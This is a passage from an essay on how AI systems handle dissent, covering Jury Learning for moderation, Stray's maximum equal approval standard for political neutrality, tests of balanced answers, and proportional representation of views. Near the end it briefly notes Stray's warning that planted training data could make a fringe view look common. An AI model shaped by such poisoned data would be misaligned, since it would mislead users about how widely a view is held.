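A moderation system gives each comment one verdict, and *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) makes explicit whose judgment that verdict follows. An ordinary classifier learns the majority label for each comment, while this one learns to predict how each individual rater would label a new comment. A moderator then sets the makeup of a jury, for instance six women and six men of various races and political views. The software draws raters who fit, predicts their votes, repeats this with other raters, and combines the results. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the verdict.

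"Jury Learning" asked 18 people who moderate communities on sites such as Discord and Reddit to design 12-person juries, and analyzed 16 of the designs. The share of non-White members was 2.9 times as large in these juries as among the raters behind the original data, and the share of non-binary members was 31.5 times as large. The juries reversed about 14% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that raters disagreed about. The model's predictions were also closer to what the chosen jurors had said, with an average error of 0.62 instead of 1.05.

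More diverse juries do not necessarily allow more dissent. Six of the moderators expected their juries to label more comments toxic, which would protect people from abuse but might also lead to angry accusations being labeled toxic. The software can choose jurors only by traits recorded in its data, and a toxicity dataset is unlikely to include what its raters eat. Twelve pork buyers of different races and genders might still agree to remove the woman's post. Gordon and colleagues warn that a moderator could also choose racist jurors, by accident or on purpose.

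### Answers that both sides accept

Jonathan Stray's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025) proposes a standard for assistants called maximum equal approval. On a controversial question, the assistant should give an answer that an equal share of people on each side would say fairly includes their view, with that share as large as possible.

Suppose 75% of a policy's supporters and 48% of its opponents approve of one answer, 60% of each side approve of a second, and 69% of supporters and 68% of opponents approve of a third. Stray's rule discards the second answer, despite its equal approval, because more people on each side approve of the third. It then picks the third over the first because the gap in approval between the two sides is much smaller.

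Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 divisive issues. They collected the usual answers of five AI models and had GPT-5.4 write one-sided answers for each side, as well as balanced answers with a short paragraph for each side. On a scale from 0 to 1, conservatives rated the balanced answers 0.68 on average and liberals rated them 0.69. Each side rated answers that took its side about 0.75 and answers that took the other side less than 0.50. Of the eight kinds of answer, the balanced one came closest to the standard on 60% of the issues.

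The standard suits disputes that are already under way. Stray writes that if people aren't debating a question, it isn't controversial and has a reasonable consensus answer. An assistant that followed this rule could tell the brother that crates are fine, because so few people object to them. Stray would make an exception for a fringe view that the user holds or that affects enough people. The assistant would then include the woman's view when answering her, but might leave it out when answering her brother, who could learn something from it.

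### Whether people would put up with it

A company that builds a more challenging assistant may lose users to an agreeable rival, since people tend to prefer models that affirm them. Results on balanced answers suggest the loss could be small. Approval fell by less than 10% on average when an answer presented both sides rather than only the reader's, and ratings of fairness fell by 2% or less. But conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14% on moving money from the police to social services, so the people who care most about an issue may be the ones who leave. Participants also rated single answers in a survey rather than choosing an assistant to use every day.

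Being challenged can also hurt people. CONSIDER's designers warn that users may take an opponent's arguments as a personal attack, and that people with mental health problems are at particular risk. A refugee who chose to discuss immigration could spend an hour hearing why people like her should not be in the country. The designers suggest software that detects distress and tones down the argument, but they haven't built it.

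The simplest protection is to let people choose whether to be challenged and stop at any time. But a voluntary tool will mostly attract people who already like to examine their views, and the brother probably isn't one of them. When he asks an ordinary assistant which pork to buy, it could mention in one sentence that some people object to keeping pigs in crates and offer to explain why. It should not raise moral objections with somebody in a crisis, or ask people to defend their own right to equal treatment.

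### Which dissent gets a place

If an assistant gives every view equal space, it can make a cruel view look respectable. One participant in the study of balanced answers wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin," and others also complained of false balance. U.S. broadcasters faced a similar problem under the Fairness Doctrine, a 1949 rule that required them to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. According to Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, critics said neutrality gave fringe views too much time, and many people believe stations responded by avoiding controversial topics.

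Stray replies that equal treatment rests on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, and doesn't imply that the views are equally good. Drawing on Mouffe, he adds that people shut out of a democracy may turn to force. This is a better argument for letting people speak than for having an assistant make their case as well as it can. The people targeted by a cruel view have dignity too, and Stray accepts that fairness may require more than neutrality when one side has much more power. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) go further in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, arguing that true neutrality is neither achievable nor always desirable.

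Dissenters themselves may object to balance. An abolitionist in 1836 would have hated an answer with one paragraph for slavery and one against it, but that answer would have shown readers the abolitionist case at a time when the US House of Representatives refused to discuss it.

Giving each view space in proportion to its support solves part of the problem. *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (2025) argues that a slate with one statement for a view and one against it misleads readers when one side has far more supporters, and recommends dividing the space according to how common each view is. This keeps a cruel fringe from looking like half the country, but it also gives little space to the woman and her few allies, because the rule counts supporters regardless of whether they are right. Still, even one accurate sentence about her claim is more than many summaries would include.

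All these designs require somebody to make choices. CONSIDER's designers choose the topics, a slate's organizer chooses how many statements it has, and a moderator fills the jury's seats. Stray expects it may be practical to consider as few as three to five groups on a question. He also warns that somebody could plant text in a model's training data to make a fringe view look common and get it included.

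Gordon and colleagues answer that existing systems already choose whose judgments count, without telling anyone. The raters behind the ordinary classifier in their study were 74% White, and nobody had chosen that proportion as the right one for judging abuse. They want organizations to publish the makeup of their juries and let outsiders try other combinations, much as lawyers in American courts can object when the other side removes jurors for improper reasons. A company could still publish its choices and ignore every complaint about them. To give complaints some force, it could let outsiders add topics, statements or jurors, and require its staff to give a written reason for each one they reject.
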